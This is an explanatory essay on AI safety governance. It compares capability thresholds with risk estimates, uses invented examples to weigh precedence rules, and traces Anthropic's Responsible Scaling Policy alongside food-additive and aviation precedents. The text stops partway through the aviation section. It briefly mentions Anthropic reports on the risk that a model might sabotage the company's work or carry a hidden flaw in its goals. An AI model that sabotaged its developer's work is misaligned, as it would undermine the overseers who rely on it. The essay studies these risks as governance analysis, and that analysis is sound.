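# Which Prevails When a Capability Threshold and a Risk Estimate Disagree

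## Two ways of judging a model, and why they disagree

Companies that build the most advanced AI models, and the governments that regulate them, must decide under what conditions each new model may be put into use. They use two kinds of judgement to do this. Evaluators judge the model's capability by testing whether it can do particular dangerous things, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon, and comparing the result with a level the company set beforehand. To judge risk, analysts estimate how likely the model is to contribute to serious harm over some period, given how the company plans to release it.

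At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI developers promised to set out the points at which severe risks would become intolerable without adequate safeguards. The safety policies published since then mostly define those points by what a model can do. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites a count by the evaluation group METR, which found capability thresholds in nine of twelve policies. Risk estimation is arriving later, partly through regulation. The code of practice under the EU's AI Act calls for developers of the most capable models to model and estimate their risks by "state of the art" methods, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that it does not define those methods. A developer that judges a model both ways can get conflicting answers, so it needs a precedence rule, which is a rule written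 in advance for what happens when they conflict.

### The terms

A capability threshold is a predefined level of model ability at which a developer must add safeguards or analysis. For example, a model crosses OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyberattacks if, among other things, it can automate an attack from start to finish against reasonably well-defended targets. The threshold verdict is the finding that a model has crossed the threshold, that it has not, or that the developer cannot rule out that it has.

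A risk estimate is a judgement of how likely a harm of stated severity is over a stated period. For example, analysts might put the chance that criminals will use a certain model to do a billion dollars' worth of damage at 1 in 1,000 a year. The estimate can also be a word such as "low", if the analysts have said what harm and what period they mean. If filters and account checks would reduce the 1 in 1,000 chance to 1 in 20,000, the lower figure is the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after accounting for safeguards.

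The risk limit is the highest estimated risk that a developer or regulator will accept, for instance 1 in 10,000 a year for that same billion-dollar attack. Many papers call it a "risk threshold", which is easy to confuse with a capability threshold. Older industries have had such limits for decades. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that in American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year counts as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

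AI developers seldom state a numerical risk limit. OpenAI's framework defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but attaches no probability to it. The review *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the framework at 10 percent on this criterion. Without a probability, the limit cannot be compared with a risk estimate. A disagreement under such a framework may never involve two numbers, and is more likely to be over whether a "crossed" capability threshold or a "low" risk estimate should carry more weight.

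### What goes into an estimate besides ability

Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop of 22 experts, treat a model's capabilities as sources of risk, not as risks in themselves. Whether a capability leads to harm also depends on who might misuse it, which targets they would choose and how well those targets are defended. A capability test measures none of these factors, so it can overstate or understate the danger.

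The arithmetic that Anterola and colleagues use for cyberattacks makes the point exactly. For each route of attack, the expected harm in a year is

E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts, P the probability that an attempt succeeds and h the harm from a success. The risk that AI adds is the difference between this product with the model's help and without it, summed over all the routes. They then multiply the sum by a factor for access. The factor is 1 for a model that anyone can reach through a public interface and less than 1 for a model open only to vetted customers. It can exceed 1 for a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone may download, since a user can then copy the model and strip out its safeguards. Greater ability raises P, and it may raise N by letting less skilled people try. The number of people who want to attack in the first place,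 the state of the defences and the access factor lie largely outside anything a capability test measures.

The paper's worked case shows how much access alone can change a risk estimate. It sets the inputs at the level of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026 that completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts. To keep the added harm below a billion dollars a year, the developer would have to hold effective exposure to about 1.5 percent of what public access would give. This implies added harm of roughly 67 billion dollars a year under full public access. The threshold verdict would be the same at either level of access. These figures are rough because they rest on the paper's own illustrative inputs, and the billion-dollar mark comes from a California law that applies it to a single incident, not a year's total. Public access takes the added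 harm past the mark across the paper's whole range of assumptions, but whether vetted access would keep it below depends on the inputs.

A risk estimate can also rise while a model stays below a capability threshold. An attack usually has several stages, and the attacker must complete all of them, so the overall chance of success is the product of the probabilities for each stage. If there are five stages, each with a 50 percent chance of success, the overall chance is about 3 percent. A model that raises each stage to 60 percent raises the overall chance to nearly 8 percent, about two and a half times as high. Because the improvement at each stage is modest, the model might still fall below the threshold on a test of any single stage. If a very large number of users get this help, the added risk may be considerable.

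Some of the disagreement comes from the tests. Testers often draw out less of a model's ability, a process called elicitation, than a determined user would. Ziosi and colleagues list the usual reasons: less computing time, fewer attempts and poorer tools. In the network simulation, success kept rising with the amount of text the model could process and showed no plateau, so a model that fails all ten attempts at one limit may succeed at a higher one. A "not crossed" verdict therefore applies only to the level of effort tested. Risk estimates also have errors, which are usually larger and harder to see.

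The wording of the threshold also matters. In the 2025 versions that Anterola and colleagues compared, OpenAI's cyber thresholds name abilities, while Google DeepMind's refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", which already involves a good deal of risk estimation. A model can therefore meet OpenAI's "High" level without meeting Google DeepMind's threshold, and a conflict between verdict and estimate at one company might not arise at the other for the same model.

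### Apparent and real disagreement

Many of these conflicts are only apparent, because the two judgements are about different things. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes the usual practice in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). Developers use two thresholds. They first ask whether the model has an ability that could enable extreme harm if they released the model without further safeguards. If it does, they ask whether safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable. A company can therefore say in one document that its model has crossed a dangerous level and that the risk is low without contradicting itself, because the first statement is about the model before safeguards and the second is about the release after them.

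The choice of baseline can also make the two judgements disagree. Some developers estimate only marginal risk, meaning the risk their model adds to that from existing tools, including competitors' models. Marginal risk can be low while total risk is high, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can climb unnoticed when each new model is compared with the last. The two judgements may also concern harms of different sizes. The California law counts an event that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries as catastrophic, while OpenAI's definition starts in the thousands, so a model could look worrying under the first definition and unremarkable under the second without any contradiction.

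A threshold verdict and a risk estimate really disagree only when both concern the same model, with the same access and safeguards, and the same harm over the same period. For a specific release the developer is considering, the threshold verdict implies that the release needs more protection, while the estimate puts its risk under the limit with current safeguards, or the reverse. Labelling the two judgements more clearly cannot remove this conflict.

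### The proposal of Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI (2024), is the fullest early treatment of how the two judgements should fit together. It distinguishes two uses of a risk limit. In direct use, the developer estimates a model's risk, compares it with the limit and considers the result in its decision. The paper's example of a limit is that the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause a certain amount of damage must not rise by more than a set number of percentage points. In indirect use, analysts work out beforehand which abilities, under which safeguards, would push the risk past the limit, and set the capability thresholds there. Evaluators then only need to test a model's abilities.

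They mainly recommend the indirect use, in which developers define risk limits, derive capability thresholds from them, and rely mostly on the thresholds when making decisions. Risk limits are more principled because harm is what everyone ultimately cares about, but nobody can yet estimate AI risks reliably. Direct use could grow as estimates improve, but even then, estimates should inform decisions and not determine them.

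This advice is sensible, and it prevents some conflicts, since a threshold derived from a limit will tend to agree with it. But the agreement holds only under the conditions the analysts assumed. If they set the threshold with public access in mind and the company then releases the model only to forty vetted laboratories, the verdict and the estimate disagree again. "Inform, not determine" is also not a precedence rule, so a developer that has followed the advice and finds an estimate above the limit for a model below the threshold still does not know what it must do.

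Expert opinion is no firmer on the matter. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 specialists in autumn 2024 how far they agreed with a list of statements, on a scale from −2 to 2. The statement that risk limits should inform deployment decisions scored 1.22. Using the limits to set capability thresholds, as Koessler and colleagues prefer, scored 0.56. The proposal that a breach of the limit should lead to a strict rule, such as a ban on deployment, averaged 0.00, mainly because respondents distrusted the estimates. On a related statement, that capability thresholds should rest on risk limits, private-sector respondents were neutral (−0.08) and the rest were mildly in favour (0.70). Schuett worked on both the survey and Koessler and colleagues' proposal, and the survey took several of its definitions from that proposal, so it is not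 a wholly independent check.

Most later work has addressed how to convert test results into estimates, which the 2024 paper left open. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) addresses this for biological weapons. Jackson and colleagues compare two general methods. One breaks a scenario into steps, sets a baseline from past incidents, and asks experts how much a given benchmark score should change the estimate for each step. The other, which *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) develops, uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link, so that the calculation includes defences as well as attacks. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) argues for combining firm guarantees against a few wholly unacceptable events with probabilities for everything else.

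Even so, the indirect route is not yet routine. Anterola and colleagues set out to follow it, and for cyberattacks they propose a threshold at the point where a model's rate of completing the whole network simulation is distinguishable from zero. But they justify that threshold by the jump in ability it marks, and say it would stand even if their harm figures changed. For biological risk, where people most want a threshold grounded in risk, they found the evidence too limited to support any number.

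### Two invented models

In a hypothetical example, a regulator sets a risk limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for a mass-casualty event to which a model contributes. Model A crosses the capability threshold for biological weapons, but its central risk estimate is about 2 in 100,000 a year, a fifth of the limit. Model B is below the threshold, but its estimate is 3 in 10,000 a year, three times the limit. Both estimates are for the developer's planned release, with the safeguards it has already committed to but none of the extra ones that crossing the threshold would require, so the threshold and the estimate really do disagree in both cases.

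Figures like these could arise as follows. Model A goes only to vetted laboratories, behind good filters. Anyone can download Model B.

| Invented inputs | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts a year by people with access | 0.1 | 3 |
| Chance that safeguards fail to block the model's help | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| Chance that the help turns an attempt into a mass-casualty event | 0.01 | 0.0002 |
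| Estimated risk a year (the product) | 2 in 100,000 | 3 in 10,000 |

Model A's help is fifty times as dangerous once someone gets it, but its estimated risk is fifteen times lower. No analyst today could defend inputs this exact for a biological attack.

The verdict and the estimate each have two possible results, so there are four combinations. The first row here includes any model that the developer cannot show to be below the threshold.

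| Threshold verdict | Estimate within the risk limit | Estimate above the risk limit |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed, or not shown to be below | **Model A.** Only the threshold gives grounds for extra safeguards | Agreement: extra safeguards, or no release |
| Not crossed | Agreement: ordinary safeguards are enough | **Model B.** Only the estimate gives grounds for extra safeguards |

Agreement between the capability threshold and the risk estimate is weaker evidence than it looks, because analysts often base the estimate on the same capability tests. If testers failed to draw out what a model can do, both judgements will be too low, and the table will list the model as below the threshold and low-risk.

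Three kinds of precedence rule could apply to Model A. A floor rule would keep the threshold's safeguards whatever the estimate. A trigger rule would make the crossing start a fuller analysis, which would then decide. An adjustment rule would let the estimate relax the default requirements. For Model B, someone must first have estimated the risk. A developer that assesses risk only after a model crosses a threshold would never produce the figure of 3 in 10,000.

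## How the three rules trade missed dangers against false alarms

Every precedence rule takes the same two inputs, T and R. T is 1 if the threshold verdict is "crossed" or "not shown to be below", and 0 otherwise. R is 1 if the risk estimate is above the risk limit, and 0 otherwise. The rule's output, A, is 1 if the developer must add safeguards and 0 if ordinary safeguards are enough.

Any sensible rule gives A = 1 when both inputs are 1, and A = 0 when both are 0. Sensible rules can differ only on models like Model A (T = 1, R = 0) and Model B (T = 0, R = 1), so there are four possible rules.

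| Rule | Formula | Extra safeguards for Model A? | For Model B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor that an estimate can raise | A = max(T, R) | Yes | Yes |
| Floor that ignores estimates | A = T | Yes | No |
| Trigger whose analysis can clear the model | A = min(T, R) | No | No |
| Unrestricted adjustment | A = R | No | Yes |

An adjustment rule that lets an estimate only relax the requirements has the same formula as the trigger rule, and one that lets it only tighten them has the same formula as the first floor rule. A policy of "taking risk estimates into account" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies whether estimates can relax the requirements, tighten them, or both.

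### A hundred invented models

Suppose 100 models come up for release and 10 of them are too dangerous for ordinary safeguards. The threshold test flags 8 of those 10, but also 27 of the 90 safe models (30 percent). The risk estimate is above the limit for 7 of the dangerous models and 9 of the safe ones (10 percent). Suppose also that the errors are independent, so the estimate is equally likely to miss a dangerous model whether or not the threshold test caught it, and equally likely to raise a false alarm about a safe model whether or not the threshold test flagged it.

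If one warning is enough, the developer misses a dangerous model only when both judgements miss it. The chance of that is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, so the developer misses an average of 0.6 of the ten dangerous models. A safe model avoids extra safeguards only if neither judgement flags it. The chance of that is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, so 37 percent of the 90 safe models are false alarms. If the developer requires both warnings, it catches only 0.8 × 0.7 = 56 percent of the dangerous models but adds safeguards to just 0.3 × 0.1 = 3 percent of the safe ones.

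| Extra safeguards if | Missed dangers (of 10) | False alarms (of 90) |
|---|---|---|
| Either judgement warns (floor that an estimate can raise) | 0.6 | 33.3 |
| Both warn (trigger) | 4.4 | 2.7 |
| The estimate warns (unrestricted adjustment) | 3 | 9 |
| The threshold verdict warns (floor that ignores estimates) | 2 | 27 |

Doctors face the same choice when they combine two imperfect tests. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, use the usual names "believe the positive" for acting on either positive result and "believe the negative" for acting only when both are positive. They also describe a weakness of testing in sequence: a patient whom the first test wrongly clears never gets the second, however good it is. The trigger rule has this weakness. Of its 4.4 missed dangers, 2 never reach the fuller analysis and the analysis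 wrongly clears the other 2.4. A perfect analysis would eliminate the 2.4 and every false alarm, but the 2 would remain. In return, analysts study only 35 models instead of 100.

### What a missed danger costs

The choice between the rules is easier to see if the 100 models are in four groups, according to which judgement warns.

| Warning from | Dangerous models | Safe models | Share that are dangerous |
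|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 5.6 | 2.7 | 67% |
| Estimate only (like Model B) | 1.4 | 6.3 | 18% |
| Threshold verdict only (like Model A) | 2.4 | 24.3 | 9% |
| Neither | 0.6 | 56.7 | 1% |

Acting on either warning differs from following the estimate alone only in the third group, where it adds safeguards. Those safeguards catch 2.4 dangerous models and cause 24.3 false alarms, or about ten false alarms for each danger caught. Acting on either warning is therefore the better rule if a miss is more than about 10 times as bad as a false alarm. For the second group the same ratio is 4.5, so requiring both warnings is best if a miss is less than 4.5 times as bad as a false alarm. Between 4.5 and 10, following the estimate alone is best. Above about 95, the developer would do best to put extra safeguards on every model, regardless of either warning.

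With these numbers, following the threshold alone is never the best policy, because it protects against a group in which 9 percent of models are dangerous and neglects one in which 18 percent are. This assumes that the estimate wrongly flags only 10 percent of safe models. If it flagged more than 20 percent of them, the first group would have the larger share of dangerous models, and following the threshold alone would be best for some weightings of missed dangers against false alarms. Anyone who thinks AI risk estimates are that poor therefore has a reason to ignore them.

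Medical statisticians turn such ratios into cut-offs. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* gives an example in which missing a cancer is four times as harmful as doing an unneeded invasive procedure. The patient should then have the procedure if the risk of cancer is above 1/(4 + 1), or 20 percent. A ratio of 10 gives a cut-off of about 9 percent, which is the share of dangerous models in the third group.

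A ratio of 10 may be reasonable even when the harm in question is mass death, because a missed danger in this calculation is a model released with more risk than the limit allows, and most such models would never cause a disaster. Suppose the miss leaves a yearly chance of 3 in 10,000 of an event whose harm society values at a trillion dollars, and the extra safeguards would have removed all of that risk. The expected loss is 300 million dollars a year. If needless safeguards cost a developer and its customers 30 million dollars a year, the ratio is 10. Both sums are invented, and a modest change in either would change which rule is cheapest.

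The share of models that are too dangerous matters just as much. If it were 1 in 100 instead of 10 in 100, acting on a warning from either the threshold or the estimate would be better than relying on the estimate alone only if a miss were more than about 111 times as bad as a false alarm, because nearly all the additional warnings would be false.

Koessler and colleagues treat the balance between missed dangers and false alarms as one of three value judgements behind any risk limit, and they favour a wider safety margin where harm is graver and harder to undo. One of their examples is the Dutch nuclear industry's limit, which allows a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000 for an accident that kills ten people but only 1 in 10 million, a hundred times lower, for one that kills a hundred. A developer that agreed could reasonably use a floor for biological weapons and an adjustment rule for online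 fraud.

### When both judgements rest on the same tests

The example's shakiest assumption is that the threshold verdict and the risk estimate err independently. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of cyberattack risk on scores from two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench. Human experts and experts simulated by language models turned the scores into estimates. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes a similar exercise, in which experts saw the hardest Cybench task that a hypothetical model could solve and estimated how likely a criminal group using the model would be to develop and deploy malware. Weak testing would lower such an estimate and also make the model less likely to be judged over the threshold.

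Hudak, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *A joint meta-analysis framework for the accuracy of two diagnostic tests*, set out the arithmetic. If the two tests detect real cases at rates s₁ and s₂, the chance that both miss the same case is

(1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) + c

where c measures how far the misses coincide. It is zero if the errors are independent, and it cannot exceed the smaller of s₁ and s₂ minus their product. In the example that maximum is 0.7 − 0.56 = 0.14, so the chance that both judgements miss a dangerous model can rise from 0.06 to 0.20. Under "either warns", missed dangers then go from 0.6 to 2. The estimate now misses every dangerous model that the threshold test misses. Halfway to the maximum, the figure is 1.3.

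The same overlap reduces the trigger rule's missed dangers from 4.4 to 3, because the two judgements now tend to catch the same models. If false alarms stay independent, acting on either warning gives 2 missed dangers and 33.3 false alarms. This is worse than following the threshold alone (2 and 27), because the estimate adds 6.3 false alarms and catches no more dangers. If false alarms overlap as fully as the misses, acting on either warning gives the same results as the threshold alone, and acting only when both warn gives the same results as the estimate alone. A miss would then have to be 18 times as bad as a false alarm, not 10, to justify acting on either warning.

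Overlap on this scale occurs in medicine. Fanshawe and colleagues studied patients who took a stool test for bowel cancer twice. The first test found nine of the ten cancers. If the two tests' errors had been independent, acting on either positive would have been expected to find 99 percent. But the second test missed the same cancer, so detection stayed at 90 percent, while another 48 of the 1,299 patients without cancer got a false alarm. The study included too few cancers to establish the size of the effect.

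Hudak and colleagues had more data, from 11 studies of two ultrasound signs of Down syndrome, a short thigh bone and a short upper-arm bone. The estimated detection rate for "either sign" was 58 percent when the signs were assumed to be independent, but 41 percent after allowing for overlap. In their other case, a clinical scoring rule and a rapid antigen test for streptococcal throat infection, the correction only lowered the rate from 97 to 96 percent. The correction was smaller because the scoring rule and the antigen test measure different things, whereas two short bones in the same fetus are largely the same sign.

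*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies this reasoning to AI, suggesting that two sources of evidence can add to each other's weight if they rely on sufficiently different mechanisms. AI risk estimates partly meet this condition because only some of their inputs come from the capability tests. With complete overlap, the estimate would never catch a dangerous model that the tests missed, but wide access can create a danger that only the estimate catches. The figure of 2 is therefore a worst case. The true figure is closer to 2 when the danger lies in an ability that the testers failed to draw out. Because c can also be negative, analysts might bring missed dangers below 0.6 by deliberately looking for dangers that the tests could not detect.

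### Unknown error rates and graded safeguards

Nobody knows the real error rates of either judgement. Researchers can check a medical test against a biopsy, but they have no comparable way to check whether a model is dangerous. Almost every model would be expected to go a year without a disaster, including one at three times the risk limit. A long record of verdicts and estimates would not reveal the rates either. Fanshawe and colleagues mention a "rule of three" for cases with no reliable reference, under which analysts can recover the error rates if each subject has at least three test results. Two are too few because the record would show only how many models fall into each of the four groups, which gives three independent proportions. Even if errors are independent, there are five unknowns: the share of dangerous models and two error rates for each judgement. A third judgement, perhaps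 from an outside evaluator, would help only if it did not repeat the same errors.

The trigger rule is especially vulnerable to this ignorance because a "not crossed" verdict ends the inquiry. According to Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, the value of such a verdict depends on the gap between how often a test procedure brings out harmful behaviour in a dangerous model and how often it does so in an acceptable one. If the rates are 90 and 10 percent, a single clean result divides the odds of danger by nine. If both are 90 percent, a clean result provides no evidence either way. A published attack success rate does not distinguish the two cases.

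Even a fairly large test may provide almost no evidence about rare behaviour. Kaur considers a set of 520 prompts, a dangerous model that responds harmfully to 1 in 1,000 and an acceptable one that does so to 1 in 2,000. If the test finds no harmful responses, the odds that the model is dangerous are multiplied by 0.77, so odds of 1 to 9 become roughly 1 to 12. If the rates were 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the same result would be strong evidence that the model is acceptable. Whether a clean result justifies skipping the fuller analysis therefore depends on the kind of harm.

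The calculation also assumes that the error rates stay fixed, but a developer that knows the rule has a reason to focus its efforts on whichever judgement can clear its model.

Finally, safeguards come in degrees. With danger at 1, 9, 18 and 67 percent in the four groups, a developer might do nothing extra for the first, add account checks and monitoring for the middle two, and restrict access for the last. A formula with a yes-or-no answer can't express that policy. Treating the estimate as yes or no also makes an estimate just under the limit count the same as one a thousand times lower.

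The threshold verdict also has a middle value, "cannot be shown to be below", which the example counts as a crossing. Medicine has a further rule for tests with an indeterminate result, "believe the extreme", in which only patients with an unclear first result take the second test. The equivalent for AI would require extra safeguards for a model clearly above the threshold, whatever the risk estimate, and ordinary safeguards for a model clearly below it. The estimate would decide only the unclear cases, so the rule would be a floor for some models and a trigger for others.

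## The threshold as a floor that no estimate can lower

Under a floor rule, the developer tests whether the model has crossed the capability threshold. If it has, a set of safeguards chosen in advance applies, and the developer may not release the model until all of them are in place, even if the risk estimate is low.

The safeguards can be a list of controls, such as a rule that two people must approve any access to the model's weights. They can also be a standard, such as a requirement that skilled attackers be unable to reliably get weapons instructions out of the model. An inspector can check a list fairly mechanically, but a standard requires someone to judge how well the controls work, which brings back some of the uncertainty of a risk estimate.

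### When the developer cannot rule out a crossing

A stricter version of the rule counts the threshold as crossed whenever testers cannot show that the model is below it. Suppose a model fails a dangerous task in all ten attempts. A model with a true success rate of 25 percent would fail all ten about 6 percent of the time, so ten failures cannot exclude that rate at the usual 95 percent confidence. To exclude a rate of 1 percent, testers would need about 300 failures in a row.

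If the threshold counts as crossed only when testing demonstrates it, the ten failures clear the model, and the developer gains nothing by testing further. Under the stricter version, the developer must apply the safeguards until it has better evidence, so it has a reason to test properly. But the stricter version also produces more false alarms, particularly for tasks that take too long or cost too much to repeat hundreds of times.

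### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

The best-known floor in AI was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In the original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" in that situation.

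Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) shows the mature form of the rule. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and required ASL-2 for every model and ASL-3 for models that crossed certain thresholds. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

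Testing began with a check on whether the model was notably more capable than the last one to go through full tests. This meant either a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training computation that also counts better algorithms, or six months of accumulated improvements in how people use and fine-tune the model. A model that met neither condition needed no further tests. For the others, Anthropic had to do four things:

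- map the likely routes to harm;
- run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills;
- show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not draw those skills out, even from a version without safety training;
- forecast, informally, whether improvements before the next round of tests would change the result.

If Anthropic could not make this case, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold. It expected that it might have to do so for a long time with models that were not demonstrably close to the threshold.

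After a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic had to show that its defences against misuse and theft met the ASL-3 standard and that the model did not need ASL-4. If the defences were not ready, it could use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. Failing that, it had to withdraw the model or, if the weakness was in security, delete the weights. It also had to pause the training of any model at least as capable until the security standard was in place. Anthropic thought these stronger restrictions would rarely be necessary.

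This floor was not absolute. In October 2024 Anthropic had replaced detailed safeguard requirements with standards based on outcomes, so its own staff had to judge whether the defences were good enough. A footnote also allowed the company to lower the required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the world's risk. The footnote therefore let an estimate of marginal risk override the threshold, which a strict floor does not allow. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, a critical essay, had already objected that the policy did not strictly require a pause and that Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

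### The activation for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. It had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need that level. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company started building the safeguards anyway because it expected a model in the near future to need them. Anthropic released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2.

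Anthropic launched Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections before it had determined whether the model needed them. *Activating ASL3 Protections* presents the decision as a precaution that let staff develop and refine the safeguards before they were needed. But Anthropic's policy already required ASL-3 for any model that the company could not show to be far enough below the threshold, so it is debatable how voluntary the decision was.

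The safeguards against misuse included classifiers, which are separate AI systems that monitor the model's inputs and outputs and block a narrow class of weapons material. They were meant to stop extended help with a weapons project, not to block single facts that anyone can look up. Anthropic also used more than 100 security controls. One limited how fast data could leave its systems, because a model's weights make a very large file and a slow transfer gives defenders time to notice a theft.

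Anthropic kept the right to remove the safeguards if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. This is consistent with a floor, since removal would depend on the model's ability, and a finding that terrorists were unlikely to use it would not be enough.

The episode also shows that a company can easily lower its own floor. Eight days before the launch, version 2.2 narrowed the threats covered by the ASL-3 security standard. The earlier text excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", while the new one excluded all sophisticated insiders, including employees with standing access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic argued that protecting against these threats was unwarranted. That may be right, but the change came just before the standard first applied to a model. Another critical essay, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety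 commitments*, appeared on the day of the launch.

### The change in version 3.0

By early 2026 the stricter version of the rule was becoming hard to apply. One of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic (2026) announced on February 10 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than the company would like. Anthropic therefore also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work.

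Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that a specific list of controls for future capability levels is "overly rigid", and that Anthropic would rather set out what sort of argument a developer should make about the risk. For example, if a model could help experts make new biological weapons, the developer should make a strong argument that using the model or stealing its weights will not make attackers significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

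| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| After a crossing | The matching ASL standard applies | ASL-3 protections continue for chemical and biological weapons; for higher thresholds, Anthropic lists its own plans and recommends a strong safety argument for the whole industry |
| If safeguards are not ready | Equivalent interim measures, or withdrawal of the model and a pause in training | A firm commitment to delay only in certain competitive situations |
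| Role of a risk assessment | Cannot lower the requirements, apart from the footnote about rivals | A report every three to six months weighs the remaining risk against the benefits |

The commitment to delay now covers only models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams. It applies if Anthropic is clearly ahead, or if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case. The company's main reason for these limits is a collective action problem: if one developer pauses and the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer loses its influence.

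The new approach is close to a trigger rule, but compliance is harder to check. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rests its case about misaligned models on eight claims. One is that catastrophic harm from a severe hidden flaw in a model's goals is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". An inspector can establish in an afternoon whether a classifier is running, but checking a claim like that one would mean going through the reasoning and much of the evidence again. Anthropic admits that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and it recommends that third parties decide which arguments are adequate.

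Later versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, up to version 3.4 (July 8, 2026), keep the "overly rigid" passage. Since April, the policy has also made clear that the company may choose to pause in other circumstances.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay defending the rewrite, maintains that a large voluntary pause was never a core goal of such policies. The hope was that governments with enough political will would use the companies' practices as a "floor" for regulation. Anthropic's chief executive has since called for something similar in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which outlines principles for legislation. One of his proposals, as reported in ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), is to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching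 improvements in safety. Such a law would also bind competitors, which would remove the main reason Anthropic gave for abandoning its own floor.

Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Separately, it paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). A floor would require holding a model back until its safeguards reach a standard, but Amodei describes the company's steps as voluntary.

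### Colour additives and the cost of a rigid ban

American food law has a much harder floor. The Delaney Clause, which Congress applied to food additives in 1958 and to colour additives in 1960, bans any additive that causes cancer in people or animals, however small the risk.

In 1986 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) nevertheless approved two dyes that caused cancer in laboratory animals, Red No. 19 and Orange No. 17, for cosmetics applied to the skin. It estimated the lifetime cancer risk at no more than 1 in 9 million for the red dye and 1 in 19 billion for the orange, both well below the 1 in a million that regulators often treat as negligible.

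The consumer group Public Citizen sued, and in *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987) a federal appeals court ruled against the FDA. The court accepted that the risks were trivial, but found that Congress had taken an "extraordinarily rigid" position and left no exception for small risks. During the case, the agency also argued that a dye with so small a risk does not "induce cancer" within the meaning of the law, and the court rejected that too. If it had agreed, the risk estimate would have overridden the ban by changing the finding on whether the dye induces cancer.

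The clause also covered some pesticide residues in processed food. In 1987 the National Research Council, which advises the American government, pointed out that the ban could keep a new pesticide with a slight cancer risk off the market while older, more dangerous ones stayed in use. The Environmental Protection Agency tried to exempt four pesticides because their risks were tiny, but another appeals court refused to allow it in *Les v. Reilly* (1992). Congress took pesticide residues out of the clause in the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996. The new test was "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from total exposure.

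The ban still applies to colour additives. In January 2025 the FDA withdrew its approval of Red No. 3 in food and oral medicines because the dye causes cancer in male rats, although the agency said the mechanism does not occur in humans.

### Single failures in aircraft

Aviation regulators combine a floor with a risk estimate. Under the American rules for large aircraft, as amended in 2024, a catastrophic failure must be extremely improbable, which regulators interpret in official guidance as about one in a billion per flight-hour. It must also not result from any single failure. European rules already contained both conditions, and American regulators had long told designers in guidance to assume that any single part might fail, however unlikely that was.

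It may seem odd to forbid a single point of failure whose calculated probability is already below one in a billion. But nobody can confirm such a figure by testing, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. With two independent parts, either of which can keep the aircraft safe, the figures are easier to check. If each fails once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is

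1/100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1 in 10 billion

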